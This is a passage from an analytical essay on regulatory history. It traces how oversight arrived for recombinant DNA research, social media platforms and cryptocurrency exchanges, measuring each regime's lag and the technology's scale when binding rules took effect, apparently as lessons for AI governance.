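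In 1980 Biogen, a Swiss-based company, announced plans to research and make recombinant products in Cambridge. McKibben (1980) reported that the city council revived the residents' board to consider manufacturing. The council extended the ordinance in 1981. Cambridge still became a centre of biotechnology, and Biogen has its headquarters there today. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology might have attracted companies anyway, so the industry's growth shows only that strict local rules did not prevent it.

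### How the rules came off

NIH loosened the guidelines in steps. In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain by accident. Experiments had produced no harmful effects, and by 1978 NIH considered its original rules unnecessarily restrictive. The revised version of December 1978 eased containment and required NIH to publish each further proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. NIH also added 14 members to the committee that month, six of whom were not biologists.

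NIH cut the requirements for K-12 work again in January 1980, when about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used that strain. In July 1981, five years after the guidelines appeared, it exempted K-12 work, so most of the research they had covered no longer had to follow them.

In April 1981, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code with no penalties. But in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version by Susan Gottesman, one of its members, that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. NIH proposed abolishing the committee in 1996 (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996) but kept it in a reduced role for another two decades.

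David Collingridge recommended something close to this for technologies with unforeseeable effects, except that here it was the rules that people could easily correct. The drug laws were harder to undo. Economists were still arguing about the cost of the 1962 effectiveness rule decades after Congress passed it.

### Insulin and the 1986 framework

In 1978 Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded two years earlier, and its academic partners made human insulin in *E. coli*. Because they synthesized the gene chemically, they avoided the strictest containment rules for DNA taken from primates. A rival Harvard group working with natural human DNA had to take its experiment to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. The FDA approved Genentech's insulin, which Eli Lilly sold, in October 1982.

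Counting from the 1976 guidelines, the regulatory lag was 1976 − 1982, or minus six years, and scale at oversight was zero. However, the guidelines did not bind Genentech because it was a private company. A much older law requiring FDA approval for new drugs did apply to its product, so recombinant insulin met strict oversight partly because it happened to be a medicine.

The White House extended that approach in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among existing agencies without new legislation. The FDA dealt with drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture with engineered plants and animal vaccines, and the Environmental Protection Agency with microbes released into the environment, including those used as pesticides. The reasoning was that a product's properties matter more than how it is made. NIH's guidelines continued to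 cover research.

Five agencies formed a committee to align their rules, but by 1990, Fredrickson reports, the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend until the committee was reformed. Britain took the simpler route of making its workplace safety regulator the statutory authority for the whole technique.

### Did Asilomar succeed?

Many writers treat the episode as a model. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares it with nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. Reynolds calls the regime a success because the feared epidemics never came, the industry flourished, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily and wrote them into licensing contracts. The National Library of Medicine adds that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen.

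Fredrickson had more reason than most to claim the credit, but he thought such evidence should not count. People at Asilomar had to decide without knowing what would happen, so neither the absence of disaster nor the value of the later discoveries can show that they decided well. Edward Parson also pointed out about this case that one would expect a clean record if the rules were good, but also if the danger was never large.

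The loosening of the rules helps distinguish between these explanations. If containment had been holding back a serious danger in K-12 experiments, accidents should have appeared after 1981, when laboratories could do most of that work under ordinary good practice. None of the feared epidemics followed. In a direct test reported in 1979, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH found that mice did not become infected after swallowing or being injected with weakened K-12 carrying the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus.

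In ordinary work with K-12, the risk was probably small from the start, and the guidelines probably prevented few if any accidents. The same evidence is little help in judging the risk of work with dangerous microbes and toxin genes, which stayed restricted for longer.

Some of the reassuring evidence was available in 1975, when Anderson and a colleague presented data at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on such findings. A slower conference might have started with milder rules. Still, the burden on research was modest, with a seven-month pause on some experiments and then nearly four years of strict containment before the first real easing.

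Asilomar was less successful at calming the public. Time's *Doomsday* reported that newspapers, which had paid little attention before, then ran exaggerated scare stories. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recrimination. When a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he tried to avoid the question, then said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* Public fear eased later, as evidence accumulated and lay members joined the NIH committee. Reynolds thinks the calm also had a drawback, because Americans hardly discussed genetically modified food until the late 1990s, when it was already being grown, and opponents made use of the lack of earlier discussion.

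### What the organizers left out

Historians have criticized the conference for what it didn't discuss. Susan Wright, who wrote a history of the early regulation of genetic engineering, argues that the conference was meant to support a decision already made to have NIH develop voluntary controls. According to her account, quoted in *Spineless Again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now, the organizers therefore had to exclude the technique's future military, industrial and medical uses from discussion. Matthew Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) also focuses on the roles of money and weapons.

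Some scientists made a related objection at the time. On the third day, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, signed by the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith among others. The signatories doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

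South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) explains that the organizers left out weapons because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already banned them. The NIH committee gave the same reason in June 1982, when it voted against adding a ban on weapons work to its guidelines. That reasoning was weak, because the Soviet Union had signed the convention and was secretly expanding its weapons programme. But the NIH rules, which were enforced by withdrawing American grants, could not have stopped it either.

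Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was already present at the Asilomar conference, though the agenda gave little sign of it. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, three months before the meeting. Scientists from Merck, Searle and General Electric attended. One of them, A. M. Chakrabarty, was the inventor in the 1980 Supreme Court case that allowed patents on engineered organisms. The organizers did give industry some attention, warning in their summary statement of serious problems from large-scale use and advising against large cultures that might make harmful products.

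Berg later argued that Asilomar worked because it kept to a question scientists could answer, and that a conference of this kind would collapse into acrimony if it took on religious, moral and economic disputes. He was probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in four days. But Cambridge's board of residents considered the risks for months and reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH, which suggests that letting the public decide would have delayed the research more than restricted it. The board's review also gave the rules a legitimacy that a conference of guests chosen by Berg could not.

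### Mirror life

The closest recent parallel to the 1974 letter concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune defences, digestive enzymes and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by fitting particular shapes, so they might fail to recognize or destroy it.

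In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* that these bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural checks. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

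Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) reports that the meeting had five themes and too many interests for a single focused debate like the one in 1975. Later that year, researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss mirror life and disagreed about where research should stop. Some wanted limits on mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins, while others wanted to use them to make medicines.

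As of late 2026, nobody is known to have built a mirror cell, and the restraint still appears to be voluntary. It resembles the pause of 1974 more than the guidelines of 1976, because there is no dedicated inspector and no agreed penalty. Moving from a pause to guidelines may also be harder this time. NIH could loosen its rules because scientists tested crippled bacteria in the laboratory and found them feeble. Researchers can already expose immune cells to mirror molecules, but fully testing a mirror bacterium would require making one.

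## Social media: regulation after billions of users

Researchers worked under recombinant DNA rules for six years before anyone sold a product made with the technique. Facebook, by contrast, had about two billion users when a government first threatened it with fines in the tens of millions for leaving illegal posts online. An important American law on online content was older than Facebook, but it protected companies from lawsuits.

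### A liability shield from 1996

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message a user had posted, because the company screened messages. Its rival CompuServe did not screen messages and had won a similar case in 1991. A company that tried to remove harmful material therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored it.

Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under the 1996 law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the service can remove material in good faith without losing that protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the protection applied even when a company knew about a harmful post and left it up, and other courts followed. Exceptions cover federal crimes, intellectual property and, since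 2018, sex trafficking.

Section 230 supports Sheila Jasanoff's objection to the idea that law merely trails behind technology. Congress passed it eight years before Facebook opened, and companies built their businesses on it. The European Union adopted a weaker protection in 2000, which covers services that host other people's content until they learn that it is illegal.

Another American law came before the social networks. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 limits the data companies may collect from children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission has been able to penalize violators since 2000. This is the main reason most platforms set a minimum age of 13. The law does not regulate what children see or how long they spend online.

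### How many people were using Facebook

Facebook opened in February 2004 and reached a million users by the end of the year, a billion in 2012 and two billion in 2017. YouTube followed in 2005, Twitter in 2006, Instagram in 2010 and Snapchat in 2011. TikTok launched outside China in 2017.

The table uses Facebook's published monthly user counts because they form the longest consistent series. It takes the last published figure, 3.07 billion in December 2023, as the peak.

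| Law | Penalties possible from | Lag from 2004 | Facebook users | Scale at oversight | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, child cyberbullying | July 2015 | 11 years | 1.49 billion | 49% | About A$17,000 a day |
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act | January 2018 | 14 years | 2.13 billion | 69% | €50 million |
| EU, Digital Services Act | August 2023 | 19 years | 3.05 billion | 99% | 6% of worldwide turnover |
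| UK, Online Safety Act (illegal content) | March 2025 | 21 years | Over 3 billion | About 100% | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Australia, minimum age of 16 | December 2025 | 21 years | Over 3 billion | About 100% | A$49.5 million |

These counts are worldwide. People in rich countries joined earlier, so the shares for Germany or Australia alone would be higher. Even the earliest row is well above the 20% that western steamboat traffic had reached when Congress passed its first, weak law in 1838.

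### Germany and Australia

In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the German government that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. When a youth protection body tested this in early 2017, Facebook deleted 39% of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported and Twitter deleted 1%. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act that June. It required platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. The Act applied only to posts that German criminal law already banned.

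Germany's Federal Office of Justice enforced the law. In 2019 it fined Facebook €2 million for understating the number of complaints it had received, and in 2022 it fined the messaging service Telegram just over €5 million, partly for giving users no proper way to report illegal posts. EU rules replaced most of the law in 2024.

Australia's online safety regulator, the Children's eSafety Commissioner, began work in July 2015 with the power to order large platforms to remove bullying aimed at a child. The office later took on adults' safety too. Since January 2022 it has been able to order the removal of several kinds of harmful material within 24 hours, and to demand that companies explain how they deal with child abuse images. It fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 in October 2023 for not answering such questions properly, and fined Telegram A$957,780 in February 2025 for answering months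 late.

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social networks. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep them off, and children and parents face no penalty.

### The European Union and Britain

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services create, act to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can demand documents, inspect offices and order changes. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers.

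Most of the Commission's larger cases about harm were still open a year later. In July 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook encouraged addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. The same month it accused TikTok of failing to protect minors, as MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), issued on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements. Investigators found that millions of these had been shown billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had hardly changed over Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission had opened proceedings in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier. Meta can still reply. A final decision could bring a fine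 of up to 6% of turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue.

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of enforcement. Ofcom first had to write detailed codes. It began enforcing age checks on pornography sites in January 2025, duties to deal with illegal content in March, and duties to protect children in July.

Ofcom's fines have so far brought in little money. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Ofcom had started with small, risky services, most of them overseas and some set up to avoid enforcement. It can ask a court to cut off a service's income or block it in Britain, but not simply because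 the service has not paid a fine. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this. He expects large companies to be more likely to pay, since most have British assets that bailiffs could seize.

Some services have changed their behaviour. When Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, it announced that the provider had introduced age checks. X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about hate and terrorist content.

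### American lawsuits and state laws

The United States has no regulator for social media safety. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write that the government relies on laws written for other industries and purposes, and they want Congress to create an expert agency. Congress passed one narrow law in 2025, the Take It Down Act. Since May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission has been able to penalize platforms that fail to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

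States went further, and in 2023 Utah became the first to require a parent's consent before a minor could open an account. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, argued that such laws violate the First Amendment, and judges blocked the laws in Utah, Arkansas and Ohio. Other courts have let states enforce their laws while the cases continue. In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to block Mississippi's law, and that November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14.

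Lawsuits have produced the largest penalties. Plaintiffs worked around Section 230 by suing over the companies' design choices, such as endless feeds, and their statements about safety, rather than what users posted. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations of state law and set a penalty of $375 million. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August the judge added $567 million and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded $6 million, but the case was a test for many similar claims. The judge upheld the verdict and Meta appealed.

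On 26 August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with nearly every state. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from minors, answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and accept an independent auditor. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

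Scientific American puts the guaranteed payment at about $12.7 billion over ten years. Another $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits and paying a matching sum. Each year's share of the full $18 billion would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general called the payouts "peanuts" and refused to join.

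The settlement works much like binding oversight of one company because a court can enforce its terms and an auditor checks compliance. But Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm (Newsday, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports the opposite concern from other critics, who think courts would have struck down some of the terms if a law had imposed them. If they are right, threatening a trial got the states some terms that their legislatures could not have required.

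### Why the rules came so late

Section 230 explains part of the delay. Under the 1838 steamboat law, a boiler explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence. Section 230 did roughly the reverse for online services, so judges dismissed many claims before the companies had to hand over internal documents. That removed one of the usual ways the public learns what a company knows. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal had to rely on leaked documents to report that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. The attorneys general began their investigation after that report. Section 230 limits lawsuits and state laws, but it never prevented Congress from setting up a regulator.

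The harms were also hard to see. A burst boiler kills people in one place on one day, whereas bullying, fraud and anxiety affect people separately, and each case may have several causes. Australia's parliament acted quickly when social media played a visible part in a mass killing. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. The parliament passed a law against hosting such videos 20 days later.

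Protections for speech limited regulation more in the United States than in Europe. The First Amendment protects much hateful or false speech, and courts have treated some rules on platforms as rules on speech. Germany could act early partly because its criminal code already prohibited the posts it wanted removed.

American politicians also disagreed about what changing Section 230 should achieve. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes Democrats who wanted to weaken the law so that platforms would remove more content, and Republicans who wanted to weaken it so that platforms would remove less. No bill could satisfy both parties.

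For years governments accepted the companies' promises. Germany did so until the 2017 test, and in 2016 the European Commission agreed a voluntary code on hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Trust in the industry was high at the time. CSIS cites a 2015 poll in which 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the United States. By the time that trust faded, Facebook was entrenched, with well over a billion users and the money to fight new rules in court.

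These causes overlap, and no study has measured how much each contributed. Britain and Australia had neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment, yet Britain's main duties on platforms took effect only in 2025. American legal protections for platforms therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### The dispute over harm to teenagers

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Such surveys cannot establish cause, and a small average effect could hide serious harm to a minority. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee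 Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times, which gives better evidence of cause. They found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived. If the average effect on teenagers is small, the delay in limiting their use did less harm than Haidt believes. A small average effect would not excuse the delay in acting against child abuse images and fraud, whose harm nobody seriously disputes.

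### Whether the new rules have reduced harm

The best evidence comes from Germany, whose Network Enforcement Act is one of the oldest social media laws. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2022) compared places with more and less far-right social media use, before and after the law. Posts became less hateful after the law. Hate crimes against refugees fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right social media use, a small effect.

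Australia's age limit has a less encouraging record after one year. Meta removed 1,536,000 accounts (*Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, The Straits Times, 2026), but children can open new accounts or use some services without one. *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% around the start of the ban to 42.1% in March and April 2026, but 81.5% had used such a platform in the previous four weeks.

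A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found even less change. Researchers surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Although 57 had lost an account, 105 had kept or created at least one, and their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The researchers suggested that weak enforcement and easy workarounds may explain the result. The sample is small, and the comparison can't show how much teenagers would have used social media in 2026 without the ban. Neither survey shows whether children's mental health changed.

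By December 2026, Britain's illegal content duties had been enforceable for 21 months and Australia's age limit for 12 months. Langlois and colleagues had eight years of figures after the 1852 steamboat law, and still could not fully separate its effect from that of better pumps. Researchers studying the effect of these rules on teenagers' mental health will face a similar problem, because platforms have also been changing their products and children's habits vary from year to year.

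## Cryptocurrency: existing regulators first, dedicated laws later

The date when binding oversight of cryptocurrency began varies by more than a decade depending on the definition, whereas nearly every definition gives a late date for social media. American officials applied existing financial rules to cryptocurrency about three years after the first exchanges opened. The European Union's dedicated regime took 14 years, and the United States still has no complete one.

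A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers instead of a bank. Whoever knows a token's secret key can send it to anyone, and nobody can reverse the payment. An exchange is a company that trades tokens for ordinary money. Many customers leave their tokens with the exchange, which holds the keys, so they depend on it much as depositors depend on a bank, but usually without deposit insurance.

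### Three years or fourteen

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, started running in January 2009. Commercial use began in 2010, when a Florida man paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas and the first exchanges opened. In March 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury, explained how its existing money-laundering rules applied to virtual currencies. FinCEN (2013) exempted people who only used the currencies but required exchanges to register, keep records and file reports. The guidance created no new law, but breaking the existing rules carried penalties. Two months later federal agents seized money from American accounts linked to Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, because it had not registered.

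The table measures each rule's lag from 2010. It also compares the approximate total value of all cryptocurrencies when the rule took effect with their peak total value of about $4.3 trillion in October 2025.

| Rule | Binding from | Lag | Market value | Scale at oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US money-laundering guidance | 2013 | 3 years | $0.5 billion | 0.01% |
| New York's BitLicense | 2015 | 5 years | $4 billion | 0.1% |
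| Japan's registration of exchanges | 2017 | 7 years | $25 billion | 0.6% |
| EU's MiCA regulation, main part | December 2024 | 14 years | $3.3 trillion | 77% |
| US stablecoin law | January 2027 at the latest | Up to 17 years | $3.9 trillion (at signing, July 2025) | 91% |

Market value rises with prices as well as use, so it may exaggerate how early the first rules were. Counts of people are rougher but give a similar result. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that 2.9 to 5.8 million people were actively using cryptocurrency wallets in 2017, and the exchange Crypto.com estimated that there were 659 million owners at the end of 2024. On those figures, Japan acted when use was below 1% of its later level, although the 2017 figure covers active users and the 2024 figure covers owners.

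The early American rules were meant to prevent money laundering, but customers later lost billions because exchanges no longer had their coins. The rules require exchanges to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and the regulators enforcing them do not check whether an exchange still holds its customers' coins.

### Mt. Gox and the first licences

Mt. Gox, based in Tokyo, handled about 70% of the world's bitcoin trading in 2013. It stopped withdrawals in February 2014 and filed for bankruptcy, reporting that 850,000 bitcoins were missing, then worth somewhat less than half a billion dollars. It later found 200,000 of them. Thieves had been draining its wallets since 2011. Customers waited until July 2024 for the first repayments in bitcoin.

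New York's financial regulator had begun an inquiry in 2013, before the collapse made it easier to argue for a licence. Its BitLicense took effect in June 2015. Companies serving New Yorkers had to hold as much of each cryptocurrency as they owed customers, meet capital and cybersecurity requirements, and submit to examinations. Several exchanges left the state rather than apply, and by the end of 2017 the regulator had issued only a handful of licences.

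In Japan the collapse led more directly to legislation. In May 2016, 27 months after Mt. Gox failed, parliament passed a law requiring exchanges to register with the Financial Services Agency. Registration began in April 2017. In January 2018 thieves stole about $530 million in tokens from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange that was operating while officials considered its application to register. The agency then inspected the industry, and from May 2020 exchanges had to keep at least 95% of customers' tokens in offline wallets and place customers' cash with a trust company.

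Other Asian governments chose differently. China barred banks from handling bitcoin in December 2013, closed its cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017 and declared all cryptocurrency trading services illegal in 2021. It also banned bitcoin mining, the computing work that maintains the record of transactions, yet Cambridge researchers estimated that about a fifth of the world's mining was still there at the end of 2021. This seems to fit Gervais's point about bans on things people do privately and without guilt. Singapore began licensing exchanges in 2020 and Hong Kong in 2023.

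### Securities or commodities

The United States had two national regulators that might have supervised exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities such as shares. Companies that issue securities must publish accounts, and the exchanges that trade them must register and follow detailed rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or oil. It can also punish fraud and manipulation in spot markets, where people buy the asset itself, but it has no general power to license spot exchanges or inspect their books.

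Which agency regulated a token therefore depended on a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves. Under that test, people hold a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Bitcoin is fairly clearly not a security under this test, because no company stands behind it, and the CFTC classed it as a commodity in 2015. A token that a start-up sells to pay its programmers looks much more like a share. Most tokens fall somewhere in between, and some become less like shares as their founders hand control to users.

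Federal judges disagreed about how existing securities law applied to crypto tokens. The SEC sued the company Ripple in December 2020 for selling its token, XRP, without registering it. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions broke securities law but its sales to the public through exchanges did not. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a different case.

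The dispute left a gap in the supervision of exchanges. The SEC argued that many of the tokens they sold were unregistered securities, which the exchanges denied, and the CFTC had no power to inspect spot markets. States required licences for transmitting money, but most of those rules were designed for companies like Western Union. An American exchange could operate for years without any federal regulator checking that it kept customers' coins separate from its own.

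### FTX in Japan and elsewhere

FTX, which Sam Bankman-Fried ran from the Bahamas, was one of the largest exchanges in the world when customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022. It could not pay them because billions of dollars in deposits had gone to Alameda Research, his trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

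The group had subsidiaries under different regulators, so customers of the same owners fared very differently.

| Part of FTX | Oversight of customers' assets | What happened to customers |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Japan | National custody rules, with the agency supervising | Withdrew their own coins and cash from 21 February 2023 |
| LedgerX (US derivatives) | CFTC rules on keeping customers' assets separate | Assets intact; stayed out of bankruptcy |
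| FTX US (spot exchange) | State money-transmitter licences | Accounts frozen; repayments from February 2025 |
| FTX.com (international) | Licence under a dedicated Bahamian law of 2020 | Accounts frozen; repayments from February 2025 |

People with claims of up to $50,000 in the FTX bankruptcy got about 119% of what they were owed, partly because FTX's investments, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic, had gained value. But the court valued claims at November 2022 prices. Someone with one bitcoin on FTX.com had a claim of $16,871 and received about $20,000 in February 2025, when a bitcoin cost about $95,000. A customer of FTX Japan got the bitcoin back two years earlier and could still have owned it then. Customers who held only dollars lost no money but had to wait more than two years.

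This is better evidence than most comparisons between countries, since the same people controlled every part of the group and the collapse hit all of it in the same week. Japanese managers could show that customers' assets belonged to the customers, not the bankrupt company. LedgerX supports the same explanation, because its customers were also safe under a similar rule.

Still, four subsidiaries are a very small sample. FTX had bought its Japanese business only in the spring of 2022, so its owners had little time to empty it. On 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy, Japan's regulator also ordered FTX Japan to keep its assets in the country, and we can't tell how much the standing rules would have achieved without that order. In the Bahamas, FTX.com had a licence under a dedicated law, which suggests that such a law is not enough on its own.

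The comparison also leaves out what Japanese customers gave up, such as a wider choice of tokens, and theft by outsiders. In May 2024, thieves stole about ¥48 billion from DMM Bitcoin, a registered Japanese exchange, and its customers avoided losses only because related companies paid.

Within the United States, the BitLicense protected New Yorkers from the collapse of FTX US, which did not serve them because it had no licence there. But Gemini, an exchange New York did supervise, froze about $900 million in its customers' lending accounts the same month, when its partner Genesis stopped paying. Those customers recovered their coins in 2024.

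### MiCA and the American bills

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) became law after FTX collapsed, but the European Commission had proposed it in September 2020, largely because of Facebook's 2019 plan for a global currency called Libra. Its rules for stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise a steady value, usually one dollar, took effect in June 2024. The rules for exchanges followed in December. An exchange needs authorization from one member country and can then operate in all of them. It must keep customers' tokens apart from its own and repay customers for losses it is responsible for. Countries could let existing companies continue without authorization until July 2026, so the regime could arguably be dated from then.

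Congress passed a stablecoin law, the Genius Act, in July 2025. Issuers need a licence and must hold a dollar of cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. If an issuer fails, token holders are repaid before other creditors. Lawmakers had a clear warning in May 2022, when the TerraUSD stablecoin and its sister token collapsed, wiping out about $40 billion in market value.

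A second bill, the Clarity Act, which the House passed in July 2025, would regulate the exchanges. According to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on the bill-tracking site Amendment, tokens could move from the SEC to the CFTC once officials certified that their blockchain was mature. Exchanges would have to register and keep customers' assets separate, while some services that operate without an intermediary company would be exempt.

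The bill failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026, with 49 votes for and 50 against. It needed 60. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it. According to Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, one of the four changed his vote for procedural reasons and the others worried about the effect on lending by community banks. The bill will die if the Senate does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks it is unlikely to pass by then. Bulusu (2026), in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, reports that a study backed by the exchange Bybit reached the same view. Democrats won both chambers in November, and some in the House are discussing a broader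 bill.

Meanwhile, the agencies have acted without Congress. By June 2026 the SEC had a taxonomy for sorting tokens, and Compliance Week's *The SEC's crypto taxonomy changes everything* (2026) urged companies facing enforcement cases to act on it at once. In August the SEC proposed two exemptions from registration and a safe harbour for tokens that it would not treat as securities (Randall, 2026, *Atkins*). The proposal would also override state authority (Alois, 2026, *Regulation Crypto Assets*). A future commission could reverse much of this because it is not set in statute.

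### Protection at last, or rules the industry wanted

The first argument for the new laws is the collapse of FTX. A requirement to separate customers' assets protected FTX's customers in Japan, and the Clarity Act would impose one on American exchanges. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) quotes Ryan VanGrack of the exchange Coinbase, who complained that tens of millions of Americans invest in products without clear oversight. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is true. Tether, which issues the biggest stablecoin, disliked some of MiCA's terms and declined to seek authorization, and exchanges stopped offering its token to many European customers.

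Davis-Diver sees the Clarity Act as special treatment that would let the industry avoid securities law while looking legitimate. NPR reports that the bill would have given most of the control to the CFTC, a far smaller regulator than the SEC. Critics regard this as an attempt to escape scrutiny, which industry executives deny. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for a 2022 bill that would have given the CFTC power over spot trading. On this reading, the industry had become entrenched and was using its money to get rules that suited it.

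The industry spent enough to raise the suspicion. Davis-Diver puts its spending on the 2024 congressional races at $133 million. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that 53 of the 58 candidates the industry's political committees backed in 2024 won. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the committees were gathering about $263 million, slightly more than the whole oil and gas industry had spent in the 2024 elections.

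Totals for the 2026 elections differ because they measure different things. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $170 million that the committees spent on races. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts the $189 million that companies had given by the middle of the year, which was 37% of all corporate election money. That sum includes $56.2 million for MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, put the total over two election cycles at roughly half a billion dollars.

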